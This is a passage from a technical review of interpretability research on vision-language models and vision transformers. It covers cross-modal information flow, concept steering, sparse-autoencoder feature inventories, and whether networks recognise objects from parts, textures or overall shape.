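Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied this to four LLaVA models. They used six types of question about photographs, and only questions that the models answered correctly. One type asked for a category, as in "Which piece of furniture is striated, bed or door?" They blocked a route in nine neighbouring layers at a time and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In LLaVA-1.5-13b, whose language model has 40 layers, they found this order:

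| Blocked route | Where blocking mattered | Fall in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Image to question | About layers 0 to 4 | About 60% on average |
| Image to question, again | Around layer 10 | About 21% on average for four question types, less for the other two |
| Question to answer position | Middle layers | Up to about 30% |
| Image to answer position | Hardly anywhere | Slight, and for one question type only |

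The early drop came mostly from patches outside the objects the question was about, and the later one from patches over those objects. Zhang and colleagues infer that the question tokens first receive information about the whole scene and then about the relevant objects. At the answer position, the probability of the right word, as measured with the logit lens, rose from near zero to between 20% and 70% around the middle of the network. The word appeared first in lower case, and its capitalised form replaced it in later layers.

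The layer numbers are approximate because the window spans nine layers. A window centred on layer 4 covers layers 0 to 8, so the first transfer may not end at layer 4.

The evidence against a direct route from image to answer is not conclusive. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) tested for such a route with activation patching, mainly in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. They paired photographs of different objects with the same question, such as "What is the person holding?", and copied the vectors of all the question tokens at every layer from one run into the other. If the answer depended on image information in the question tokens, it should have changed to match the copied vectors. In 96.7% of 61 pairs, it instead matched the image in the run that received them.

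Copying the image tokens at any single layer restored most of the other photograph's answer, while copying the question tokens had no effect at any layer. When the model names an object, the answer position apparently gets information directly from the image tokens, in later layers.

But when the prompt listed possible answers, the question tokens carried much of the object's identity in the middle layers. Three of the six question types that Zhang and colleagues used also offer two possible answers, which may explain part of the disagreement. For questions about the relative position of two objects, the information passed through the question tokens with or without a list.

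Salazar and colleagues then used knockout on the same model. They blocked the direct route from image to answer at every layer, and the model lost no accuracy in naming objects, even though patching had shown that it normally uses this route. In another test, they replaced the photograph with noise and supplied the question tokens' vectors from the original run. The model still named the right object in 81.9% of cases. The question tokens evidently hold enough information to serve as a backup, which the model uses when the direct route fails.

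A knockout that has no effect can therefore hide a route that the model relies on in ordinary use. The same applies to deletion, so when Rajaram and colleagues zeroed LLaVA-NeXT's image tokens, the model may have switched to a backup route rather than having already finished using the tokens.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) also points to the image tokens, at least for colour. It tested nine models on pairs of images, such as a blue banana and a yellow one. Copying only the text tokens' vectors changed 0 to 2% of the answers. Copying only the image tokens' vectors reproduced 97 to 101% of the full effect in the LLaVA family and DeepSeek-Janus, but 70% in Qwen2-VL. More of the information may have moved into the text tokens in that model.

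The choice of score can also make results disagree. Salazar and colleagues measured restoration by the probability of the correct answer. In one test with noise images, where the model had to locate a shape, the average restored share was only 0.08. The model had put most of its probability on "center", which wasn't one of the four allowed directions, but it ranked the correct direction above the other three every time.

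### Adding a concept at each layer

Copying whole vectors transfers everything that differs between two pictures. Steering is narrower because it adds a single direction. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Deng, Ju and colleagues, 2026) used steering to compare four kinds of concept in six models.

To get the direction for "cat", they took N = 100 pairs of pictures with and without a cat and recorded the vector h at the last token of the prompt. For each layer they computed

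v = (1/N) Σ (h(with cat) − h(without cat))

and then, for a new picture, replaced h with

h′ = h + αv

at one layer at a time. The number α sets the strength and was 1 in the main experiments.

The image pairs for entities, meaning physical objects, came from photo-editing datasets in which an editor had removed one object. Each style pair was a photograph and a stylised copy of it. Deng and colleagues compared each emotion with contentment, and abstract concepts with their opposites, such as peace with war. They also varied the prompt, asking the model to describe the picture for entities but its "deep meaning" for abstract concepts.

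GPT-4o judged whether each new description contained the added concept. The success rates below are averages over the six models, each at its best layer. The evenness index is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so it is near 0 if the successes are concentrated in very few layers and 1 if all layers work equally well. The last column describes the two Gemma 3 models (4 and 27 billion parameters). For each test picture, Deng and colleagues noted the layer at which steering brought the description closest in meaning to the concept.

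| Concept | Success at the best layer | Evenness | Most effective layers in Gemma 3 4B and 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 58.7% | 0.071 | Two peaks, in the middle and near the end |
| Visual style | 25.7% | 0.338 | Spread broadly over the network |
| Emotion | 75.4% | 0.341 | Concentrated in the middle |
| Abstract concept | 25.3% | 0.429 | Mostly late |

Deng and colleagues describe entities as highly localised, but they also say the best layers for steering them span much of the network. Both can be true if steering works at only a few layers for each picture and those layers differ between pictures. Steering abstract concepts, by contrast, has some success at many layers but usually works best in late ones.

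The entity peaks are at layers 19 and 33, which fits the 34-layer language model of Gemma 3 4B. To explain them, Deng and colleagues compared the examples that peaked at layer 19 with those that peaked at layer 33. The two groups didn't differ clearly in word meanings or concept vectors. In the first group, the effect of steering weakened after the middle layers, while in the second it stayed strong and was highest near the end. Deng and colleagues propose that the model drops some objects after recognising them and keeps refining others. But they had grouped the examples by peak layer, so some difference in how the effect changed across layers was inevitable.

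A simpler explanation for the late peak is that a vector added near the output passes through only a few more layers, so it can raise the score of the word "cat" almost directly, even if the model does nothing with the concept at that depth.

The vectors come from the last token, which gets its information only after the encoder has processed the picture, so neither peak marks the layer where the model first detects a cat. Steering at the image tokens gives a different profile. In LLaVA-NeXT, the same push on those tokens had less effect in later layers. The best layer for steering therefore depends on the token position, and also on the steering strength. At α = 5, success was high in the middle layers and collapsed in the last ones, where such a large vector disrupts the text.

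Evenness for entities was low in all six models, from 0.012 to 0.099. Deng and colleagues found that the best layers were distributed similarly in models of the same family, but considerably differently across Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and Gemma 3. They attribute the differences to architecture and training. The amount of spread also varied for abstract concepts, with an evenness index of 0.732 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and 0.299 in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL.

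The paper also reports that larger models concentrate entities, styles and emotions in fewer layers and spread abstract concepts over more. Its results support this for Qwen3-VL. In Gemma 3, however, the larger model spread entities more evenly across layers (an evenness index of 0.099 against 0.012) and emotions slightly more evenly.

Adding a vector can show that it produces a concept. To test whether the model depends on the vector, Deng and colleagues subtracted it while the object was in the picture. The model then mentioned the object much less often, especially when they intervened in deeper layers, yet the internal score for the object's name rose sharply. They suggest that the model compensates for the missing concept by drawing on the image through cross-attention. These models process image tokens and text in one sequence, so they have no separate cross-attention layers, but ordinary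 attention to the image tokens could do the same. The experiment did not measure attention, so it did not test this explanation.

Steering also worked better on ordinary photographs without the object than on blank or noisy images. In a photograph of a brass instrument, for example, adding the vector for "flower" led the model to describe the bell as a blooming metallic flower. The added vector raised the score for the object's name most on a plain white image, but the model rarely mentioned the object in its description. On random noise, the score rose less but the object appeared in more descriptions, perhaps because the texture gave the model something to interpret.

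## Whether part features appear in earlier layers than whole-object features

Probing, patching and steering all start from a concept the researcher has chosen. To build an inventory, the researcher instead extracts the features a layer contains and then works out what each one responds to. Researchers can compare inventories from several layers to test the part-based account, which predicts that features for a dog's ears, nose and legs appear no later than the feature for the whole dog.

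If a dog feature appeared at layer 5 and no ear or nose feature appeared until layer 9, that would be strong evidence against the part-based account. The reverse order would only be consistent with that account, since ears might be easier to detect than dogs.

### Taking an inventory of a layer

Single neurons are poor units for an inventory because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders offer an alternative. Venhoff and colleagues used ones that other researchers had trained on text, but it is also possible to train them on image patches. If h is the vector of one patch after some layer, the autoencoder computes

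f = ReLU(W_enc (h − b))

ĥ = W_dec f + b

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f has one entry for each feature in the dictionary, and each feature has its own direction in W_dec. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

over many patches. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second adds up the activations, which pushes most of them to zero, so a larger λ leaves fewer features active for each patch.

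Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, applied a sparse autoencoder called PatchSAE to every patch in a 12-layer CLIP encoder. PatchSAE expands each patch's vector of 768 numbers into 49,152 possible features. To interpret a feature, they averaged its activation over the patches of each ImageNet photograph, kept the photographs with the highest averages, and marked the patches where the feature was active. One feature in layer 11, for example, was active on dogs' noses.

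To test the part-based account, a researcher would sort the features into textures, parts, objects and scenes, repeat this at other layers and compare the counts. Sorting them is difficult because parts are often small in the image. A nose, for example, fills only a few of the 196 patches in most photographs, so averaging over patches favours close-ups of faces, where a nose feature is hard to tell from a face feature.

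Statistics on the selected photographs don't help much either. Lim and colleagues calculate how a feature's activation is spread over the ImageNet labels, using the entropy

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the share of the activation that comes from class c. H is zero if all the photographs have the same label. A feature for dogs in general has a high entropy because it responds to many breeds, but the labels are closely related. A feature for blue has a high entropy too, with labels that have little to do with each other. A feature for dogs' noses would look just like the feature for dogs, because both respond to the same breeds.

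### Colours and textures, then objects

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) made the sparse-autoencoder inventory of features that covers the most depths, as part of *VisualScratchpad*, an interactive tool for finding out why a vision-language model made a mistake. They trained a separate autoencoder at each of layers 2, 6, 10, 14, 18 and 22 of the large CLIP encoder, whose 24 layers they number from 0. Early layers had features for colours and simple textures, middle layers for objects, and late layers for whole scenes and events.

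That sequence has no stage for parts, but this doesn't establish that the encoder skips them, because the evidence consists of example features, without counts for each category. An ear feature in a middle layer could easily count as an "object-level" shape. The layers given for each stage are also approximate. For their case studies, Lim and colleagues chose layer 18 as the best match for objects, although it is three quarters of the way through the encoder.

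The features at layer 18 affect LLaVA-NeXT's output. When Lim and colleagues set groups of related features to zero for an underwater photograph, the matching topics disappeared from the model's caption and the rest stayed. They also tested the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. The model described a duck, though features related to rabbits were active as well. Suppressing the duck features and strengthening the rabbit ones changed the description to a rabbit. The same lines form the duck's bill and the rabbit's ears, so this drawing would be a good place to look for part features, but the case study covers only features related to the two animals.

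The earlier PatchSAE study found a similar progression in the smaller CLIP encoder. For one patch in a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge, the three most active features were hard to interpret at layer 2, represented the bridge's triangular shape at layers 5 and 8, and represented the bridge itself at layer 11. The triangle might be a part of the bridge, such as the cables meeting a tower, or an early representation of its overall shape. On average, between 149 and 299 features were active for each token at these four layers, so the top three are at most about 2% of the active features, and the rest could include features for parts such as an ear or a cable.

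Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) give counts in *From Colors to Classes*, though for neurons rather than autoencoder features. They labelled neurons in all 12 layers of four vision transformers, including CLIP and DINOv2, with single words from a list of 20,000. In each layer they kept only the neurons whose labels fitted better than average, which left roughly 320 of 768. Colours were the main category in the first layer and had almost vanished by the last. Textures and materials were common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants became dominant in the late ones. Labels were also repeated more often in early layers. In the first layer of one model, 19 neurons were labelled "green", while most labels in late layers occurred only once or twice.

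A vision transformer's attention covers the whole image from the first layer, so the architecture doesn't guarantee this order. In 2021, Maithra Raghu and colleagues found that representations are more uniform across layers in vision transformers than in convolutional networks. Dorszewski and colleagues point out that Raghu's team measured only how similar the layers were, not which concepts each one contained. The neuron labels suggest that a vision transformer still needs several layers to build an object category.

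Whether parts are among the intermediate steps remains open, because the count had categories for colours, textures, objects, places, living things, activities and a few others, but none for parts. The labelling method is also biased against part words. It compares each word with whole pictures, so it matches a neuron that responds to dogs' noses with pictures of dogs, which "dog" usually describes better than "nose". The researchers have published the full list of labels, so someone could search it for words such as "ear", "wheel" and "wing", but given this bias, finding few of them would be only weak evidence that the model lacks part features.

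In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the residual stream of every layer of another 12-layer CLIP encoder. They counted the active features but did not sort them into parts and objects. Image patches typically had 300 to 700 active features, compared with 20 to 50 for a word in GPT-2, a small language model. The class token had few active features in the early layers and many more from about layers 6 and 7. This fits a summary of the image building up around the middle of the encoder, but we can't tell from a feature count whether any of the features represents a dog.

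Joseph and colleagues ran one experiment on hair, which is close to a part. Using celebrity portraits in which blond hair is misleadingly associated with gender, they suppressed the features for blondness one layer at a time. Accuracy on the worst-affected group rose most at layers 7 and 8, from 77.8% to 81.1%. In bird photographs with misleading backgrounds of land or water, suppressing the background features worked best at layer 2. The researchers suggest that diffuse features such as backgrounds separate most cleanly in early layers, and localised ones such as hair in later layers.

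The differences between layers are too small to support strong conclusions. The accuracies for the portraits change in steps consistent with a group of 180 photographs. If so, layers 7 and 8 beat layer 11 by only one photograph. With a looser rule for choosing features, the best layers moved to 9 for hair and 5 for backgrounds. The best layer for hair was still later than the one for backgrounds, but the test measures where a feature is easiest to remove without damaging others, which may not be where it first appears.

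### Kinds of animal are not parts of animals

*Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* examines a different hierarchy: a corgi is a kind of dog, and a dog is a kind of animal. For each feature in the class token of a 40-layer DINOv2, *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* lists the ImageNet classes that activate it and finds the smallest category that contains them all. Coverage is then

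coverage = (classes that activate the feature) / (classes in that category)

One feature at layer 24 responded to seven species of bird out of the 59 classes in the category, a coverage of 0.119. Most other features at that layer responded either to a single class or to a mixture of unrelated ones. By layer 36, there were 90 features that responded to every class in a category of several classes, such as whales, woodwind instruments or warships. According to the study's discussion, early layers match the category hierarchy more closely, but in its results the match improves with depth.

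A feature that covers all the whales could represent whales as a category, or something the different species share, such as a tail fluke or smooth dark skin. We can't tell which from the class labels, because a photograph labelled "grey whale" contains both the whole animal and its parts. A rise in coverage with depth therefore shows when kinds become organised, but not whether the network assembles them from parts.

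### Probes trained on part labels

Datasets in which people have outlined the parts of objects make the labelling less subjective. *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016) compared the units of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, with 105 kinds of part from one such dataset, PASCAL-Part. It found that 34 of the parts had emerged in layer 5, by a criterion based on average precision. Human judges who looked at the network's responses accepted 59 parts.

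The two methods agreed on only 24 parts. Human judges saw 35 parts that the measurement did not confirm and rejected 10 that it did. They also found 29 parts that the dataset doesn't annotate, including smaller pieces of bicycle wheels, and some of these may be real detectors. Even so, the disagreement is a reason for caution about inventories of vision transformers, which rely largely on people looking at example images.

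*LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) introduced a test of whether a vision-language model can identify the part shown in a given set of patches. The test covers 2,840 outlined regions in 567 images of seven kinds of animal, with labels such as "dog-head" and "horse-tail". The task was chosen because a part may be impossible to identify without the context of the object it belongs to.

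A brown curve at the edge of a patch could be an ear, a leaf or the arm of a chair, so the network may have to recognise the dog before it can recognise the ear. This is the reverse of the order that the part-based account predicts. A probe for "dog-ear" will also tend to find parts late, because it can't fully succeed until dogs are distinguishable from horses. A fair test would use the label "ear" for all species.

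To settle the question, researchers would need to train probes for "ear" and "dog" on the same photographs at every layer of one encoder and score each probe against its own baseline. Such a study of a vision transformer is hard to find and may not exist, although datasets with outlined parts, such as PartImageNet, would make it possible.

*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) addresses a related question by probing whether two patches belong to the same object. In a test picture with red cars and a boat, the probe grouped patches in the early layers by surface features such as the colour red. In the middle layers it grouped them by individual object, and in the later layers by class, increasingly putting patches from different cars together.

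An encoder that behaves like this links the pieces of one car before it groups cars as a category. This order would fit both a network that assembles parts into an object and then names it, and the holistic account, equally well, because separating an object from its surroundings makes its overall form available. The probe's training labels mark objects and not parts, so the probe cannot show whether the encoder represents "wheel" at the middle stage.

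### Where a feature is active and what makes it active

Attention copies information between patches, so even a carefully labelled feature may respond to something other than what is shown in the patches where it is active. A feature active on a dog's ear could be responding to the ear, the whole head, or a "dog" signal stored in that patch.

Register tokens, the background patches with unusually large vectors from the LLaVA experiments, are an extreme case. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) summarises research by Timothée Darcet and colleagues, who found that such patches lose much of the detail about their own part of the image. A classifier given only one of these patches still does better than one given an ordinary patch. If a feature for "dog" were active in a register token, an inventory would record it at a background location, such as empty sky.

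Ro and colleagues wanted to separate whole-object features from local ones. As in the holistic account, the problem is that a feature labelled "dog" might combine evidence from the whole animal or respond mainly to fur. Their Contextual Dependency Score measures how much a feature's activity changes when the image's framing shifts slightly.

For a CLIP encoder with a grid of 14 by 14 patches, they enlarge the photograph to 15 by 15 patches and cut out two crops, one from the top left and one from the bottom right. The crops share 169 patches with identical pixels. Only the positions of these patches in the grid and a strip of the surroundings differ. For feature j, the researchers record a map of its activations on the shared patches in each crop, M₁ and M₂, and scale each map so that it adds up to 1. The score is

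CDS_j = (1/k) Σ EMD(M₁, M₂) / D

averaged over the k = 5 photographs that activate the feature most. EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the smallest amount of movement that turns one map into the other, counted as the share of activation moved times the distance in patches. D is the diagonal of the shared grid, here 13√2 or about 18.4.

A feature that is active on the same piece of ear in both crops scores 0. If all its activity moved three patches to the right, it would score 3/18.4 = 0.16, just above the 0.14 threshold that Ro and colleagues use to separate stable from unstable features in this encoder. In the three CLIP encoders they tested, between 15% and 32% of features were unstable. The unstable features were much more active on the patches with unusually large vectors than on other patches.

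They then removed either group from the patch vectors of the final layer and trained linear probes on what was left. ImageNet accuracy was as follows:

| CLIP encoder | Original vectors | Stable features removed | Unstable features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 16-pixel patches | 74.8% | 64.9% | 75.5% |
| Large, 14-pixel patches | 80.8% | 78.3% | 81.3% |
| Large, 14-pixel patches, larger images | 80.7% | 82.9% | 82.1% |

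Removing the stable features also reduced the score for labelling each region of a scene by 38 to 55%, while removing the unstable ones hardly changed it. Features tied to a place in the image evidently carry most of the information about what is where. They matter less for classifying the whole image, and in the encoder with larger images the probe did better without them. A probe can therefore recover a label such as "dog" from either group. This may be partly because subtracting features leaves behind whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, which was 10 to 18% of the variance in these encoders.

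The score doesn't show whether a dog feature responds to fur or to the whole dog, because shifting the frame by one patch leaves both in the picture. A feature that responds only to the whole animal but always activates on its head would score close to 0, as would a feature for a tuft of fur. "Stable" would therefore be a safer name for these features than "local". Ro and colleagues also examined only the final layer of CLIP, so they can't say whether local features appear in earlier layers than global ones.

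Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, trace one activation of a feature backwards through the encoder with an attribution method, which estimates how much each patch of the input contributed. The patches that contributed strongly form the feature's effective receptive field. In one photograph, a feature they call "Despair" was most active on a patch of floor. The patches that caused this activation showed spilled pills, and the feature also required a frowning face in the same picture.

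To check these estimates, they inserted patches into a blank image, starting with those with the highest estimated contributions, and measured how quickly the feature became active again. This order restored the feature much faster than starting with the patches where it had been most active. Even for features that seemed local, ordering by estimated contribution worked slightly better. An image with only a few patches is unlike anything the encoder saw in training, but both orderings have this problem, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

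Another feature Han and colleagues describe was active on open mouths, but its activity also depended on the eyes and nose, so they call it "roaring face". Labelling it by location alone would have made it a mouth feature and wrongly counted a combination of parts as a single part. The example doesn't show whether the encoder combines separate features for the mouth, eyes and nose or responds to the face as one pattern.

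Han and colleagues trained an autoencoder at each layer of a large CLIP encoder and inspected the first 100 features of each autoencoder by hand. They looked for features whose active patches didn't match the patches that caused the activation. They found few before layer 9, and all of those were active only on the class token. The share of such features was highest at layer 22, at about 14%.

Location is therefore a fairly reliable guide in early layers but less reliable in late layers, where most of the object features are. Labeling every feature by its location will therefore produce more mistakes with objects than with textures. The 14% is a rough figure because one group judged the features by eye. The group also used a Matryoshka autoencoder, which tends to place its most general features first, so the first 100 may not be typical of the rest.

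These mismatches could hide the features that the holistic account predicts. If a feature that summarizes the whole dog is active on scattered background patches, its example images look incoherent, and a person sorting features will probably discard it as uninterpretable. That person is much more likely to keep an ear feature that is active on ears in every picture.

### How the dictionary can create or hide a whole

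The sparsity penalty can merge parts into a whole that the network doesn't represent. Suppose the vector for a patch on a dog's face contains an "ear" direction and a "nose" direction, at right angles and each with strength 1. An autoencoder with a separate feature for each has a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the vector equally well with an activation of √2, so its penalty is only 1.41λ. This assumes that all feature directions have the same length, as they do in the autoencoders of Joseph and colleagues. If the two directions always occur together, training favours the merged feature, and the inventory lists a "dog face" feature although the network represents only an ear and a nose.

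An inventory of features is most likely to list a combination of part features as one whole-object feature in later layers. In the first layers, parts such as the ear and the nose usually lie in different patches, so their directions seldom occur in the same vector. They often do once attention has spread information between the patches. An inventory could therefore show parts early and wholes late simply because the directions for the parts have been mixed into the same vectors.

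A large dictionary can do the opposite and split one feature into many. A general "dog" feature may give way to separate features for spaniels, dogs in snow and dogs seen from the side. Someone searching for a "dog" feature might then not find one at that layer, even though a linear probe could read the category there. In a related effect called absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a general one. If the "spaniel" feature already includes the direction for drooping ears, the "ear" feature can stay inactive on spaniels and appear to be missing. *VisualScratchpad* reports a practical version of this problem. After the researchers removed one feature to suppress a concept, the concept could return through a related feature, so they had to suppress features in groups.

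A layer comparison should hold up across dictionaries of different sizes. The PatchSAE study varied the size only at layer 11. It reported how well the autoencoders reconstructed their input and how sparse they were, but not whether part or whole-object features appeared. Training the autoencoders with identical settings also doesn't make layers comparable. In the same study, twice as many features were active at layer 5 as at layer 11.

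Even if these problems were solved, and an ear feature reliably appeared at layer 5 and a dog feature at layer 9, that order would not show that the dog feature is built from the ear feature. The encoder could compute "dog" from a fur texture at layer 5 without using the ear feature. Both features might also depend on a third that appears early, such as a rounded outline. Distinguishing these cases requires tracing how one feature influences the next.

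## Experiments with isolated, scrambled and recombined parts

In an ordinary photograph of a dog, the ears, nose and fur appear together in the same arrangement, so neither a probe nor an inventory of features can easily separate their effects. Researchers can separate them by showing one part alone, rearranging the parts or building a different object from the same pieces, then checking whether the "dog" response remains.

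### The interaction score

Let r(x) be a network's response to image x, such as its score for the class "dog". If the dog consists of several parts, the interaction score is

I = [r(whole) − r(blank)] − Σ [r(part i) − r(blank)]

where each part appears by itself on a blank background. Networks give even a blank image some score for "dog", and without the subtraction the sum would count that score once for every part.

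The numbers in this example are invented, and the blank response is already subtracted:

| Image | Response |
|---|---|
| Ears | 1.0 |
| Nose | 1.5 |
| Fur | 2.0 |
| Whole dog | 9.0 |
| All parts, scrambled | 5.0 |

The single parts add up to 4.5, so the interaction is 9.0 − 4.5 = 4.5. The scrambled image keeps the parts but loses their arrangement, so 9.0 − 5.0 = 4.0 of the interaction depends on arrangement. The remaining 0.5 comes from having all the parts in one image, wherever they are.

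A network that only added up its responses to the parts would have an interaction of zero, and scrambling the parts would not change its response. In the example, the sum of the responses to the parts accounts for half of the total response, and most of the other half requires the parts to be in their places. This result is equally consistent with the network detecting the parts and their spatial relations or detecting the overall form. A local signature can make the interaction negative. If each part included enough typical fur for a response of 8, the three parts would add up to 24, while the whole dog might give only 9.

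The choice of response matters, because a nonlinear output can create an interaction. Suppose a network really does tally parts. Its score starts at −4 for a blank image, and the ears, nose and fur add 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. A logistic function then converts the score into a probability:

| Image | Score | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | −4.0 | 1.8% |
| Ears | −3.0 | 4.7% |
| Nose | −2.5 | 7.6% |
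| Fur | −2.0 | 11.9% |
| All three | 0.5 | 62.2% |

The interaction is zero when measured on the scores but about 42 percentage points when measured on the probabilities, even though the network doesn't combine the parts. Converting scores to probabilities can also hide an interaction. If fur alone brings the probability to 98%, the other parts and their arrangement can together add at most two percentage points.

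Using the scores avoids this problem at the output, but the network has similar steps inside it. A feature that becomes active only when the tally passes 3 would stay inactive for each part alone and respond to all three together. Comparing the whole dog with the scrambled one is safer. A pure tally gives both images the same total, so any later function of that total also gives them the same result. A nonlinear step can therefore shrink an effect of arrangement, but it can't produce one from a tally.

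### Classifiers limited to small patches

A network can classify photographs well without using how their parts are arranged. Brendel and Bethge (2019) showed this in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. They modified ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, by replacing many of its filters with ones that cover a single position, so that each unit in the last layer depended on a square only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. In these modified networks, called BagNets, a linear classifier scores each square for all thousand ImageNet classes, and the network averages the scores over the image.

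The BagNet with 33-pixel squares, each covering about 2% of a 224 by 224 pixel image, had the right class among its top five guesses for 87.6% of images. With 17-pixel squares, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet.

The squares with the highest scores show what the networks relied on. Some showed parts of the object, such as a flamingo's beak, and eyes and legs were important for identifying animals. Others showed things outside the object. For example, BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

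BagNets are built to use a tally, so their accuracy shows only that a tally is enough for much of ImageNet. To find out whether ordinary networks also use something like a tally, Brendel and Bethge ran a version of the interaction test that starts from the whole photograph. They replaced separate squares with their average colour, first one at a time and then all together, which masked about a quarter of the image. In a tally, the loss from masking all the squares together equals the sum of the losses from masking each one alone. In VGG-16, an older convolutional network, the two were nearly equal for squares more than about 30 pixels apart. Interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks.

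The test measures agreement by correlation, which ignores scale. If the joint loss were twice the sum of the single losses in every photograph, the correlation would still be perfect, so the test can miss this kind of interaction.

They also turned photographs into textures that keep the statistics of local features but lose the global layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the images hard to recognise. For this network, the evidence favours a tally or a local signature, but it doesn't distinguish between them, because a square 33 pixels wide can contain an eye or a tuft of fur.

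### Texture against outline

In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks follow texture or shape when the two conflict. They made images with the outline of one object and the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. According to a summary by Doshi and colleagues, people chose the shape about 95% of the time, while networks such as ResNet-50 chose the texture in 70 to 80% of trials. The local-signature account predicts the networks' preference for texture.

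The usual measure is shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias is calculated only from images for which the network names either the shape or the texture, so a network can score highly even if it can hardly recognise shapes. For example, a network that names the shape in 30 of 1,200 images, the texture in 10 and something else in the rest has a shape bias of 75%.

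Doshi and colleagues used test images that paired the shape of one class with the texture of another. When they removed the texture from the background and left it on the object, shape bias rose substantially across 86 networks, even though the networks were unchanged. Training on stylised images, in which texture no longer predicts the class, raises shape bias by about as much. Even in a ResNet-50 trained this way, the image regions that most influenced the answer were often small patches rich in texture.

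In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) report that vision transformers have a higher shape bias than convolutional networks of similar size. They worked mainly with DeiT, a family of transformers trained on ImageNet. When they trained a small DeiT only on stylised images, its shape bias reached 0.93, close to that of people, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs was just 52.5%.

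They then added a second summary vector to the network and trained it to imitate a shape-biased convolutional network. Answers read from the new vector were less accurate than those read from the class token (67.7% versus 75.3%) but had a higher shape bias (0.47 versus 0.39). The same encoder can therefore give answers that depend more on shape or more on texture, depending on which vector is read. A high shape bias also does not show whether the network uses parts or the overall form.

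### Shuffled photographs and rearranged silhouettes

Naseer and colleagues tested the effect of arrangement more directly by cutting photographs into square pieces and shuffling them. DeiT kept more of its accuracy than convolutional networks did, and moderate shuffling lowered its accuracy only slightly. A version trained without position vectors was even less sensitive to the order of the pieces. Accuracy peaked when the pieces matched the network's 196 patches, because shuffling then moved the patches without cutting through them.

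How to interpret scrambling results depends on the size of the pieces. With a few large pieces, accuracy should drop little whether the model tallies parts or recognizes local signatures. With 196 pieces, each is 16 pixels wide, which is usually smaller than an ear in a close-up. Accuracy that remains with pieces this small looks more like recognition from local signatures than from a tally of parts.

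*Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021) trained a transformer on photographs altered patch by patch, some of them by shuffling. The photographs kept their original labels, although people could no longer tell the class. The network learned features that were useful for ordinary photographs but made it less robust on harder test sets. A supervised transformer can evidently learn cues that survive shuffling.

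Silhouettes rule out texture as an explanation for the result, which natural photographs cannot do. In 2018, Nicholas Baker and colleagues scrambled the parts of silhouettes while preserving many of their local edges. They concluded in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* that the networks encode edge segments and how neighbouring segments relate, but are not sensitive to how these fit together as a whole.

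In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, Baker and Elder (2022) later compared people and networks on animal silhouettes and on altered versions that disrupted the configuration but preserved the local features. According to Doshi and colleagues, Baker and Elder cut each silhouette in half horizontally, flipped the lower half and rejoined the halves. A bear altered this way still has its head and legs, but the legs face the wrong way. These "Frankensteins" confused people but not the networks, according to eeDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don’t Match Human Visual Processing*.

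With no fur visible, the networks must have used the outline, apparently in pieces. This supports a tally of parts, or a local signature made of a short stretch of contour, such as the curve of a paw, over any account that needs the whole animal. However, flipping is a mild manipulation. Doshi and colleagues point out that it does little to a symmetric shape. It also leaves the upper half of the animal intact, so a network could be sensitive to the arrangement of a face and still pass the test.

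### The same pieces in two arrangements

All these results come from networks trained on labelled photographs, and most of those networks are convolutional. The encoders in vision-language models usually learned from captions, and Doshi and colleagues included several of these encoders in a stricter test.

Each test item is a visual anagram, a set of 16 square pieces that form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. The researchers made the pieces with an image generator that starts from noise and removes it in steps. At every step, they combined two estimates, one that moved the image towards a wolf and one that moved the rearranged image towards an elephant. The set has 72 pairs drawn from nine kinds of animal, all in black paint on grey.

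The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which the network recognises both images:

CSS = (1/N) Σ [first image correct and second image correct]

With nine possible answers, guessing gets both arrangements right 1/81 of the time, or about 1.2%. A network that tallies the 16 pieces regardless of position gives both arrangements the same answer, so it scores zero. Reducing a network's use of texture can by itself raise its measured shape bias, but not this score.

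| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy | CSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | Labels | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Labels | Not given | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images alone | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Captions | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Captions | Not given | 77.8% |

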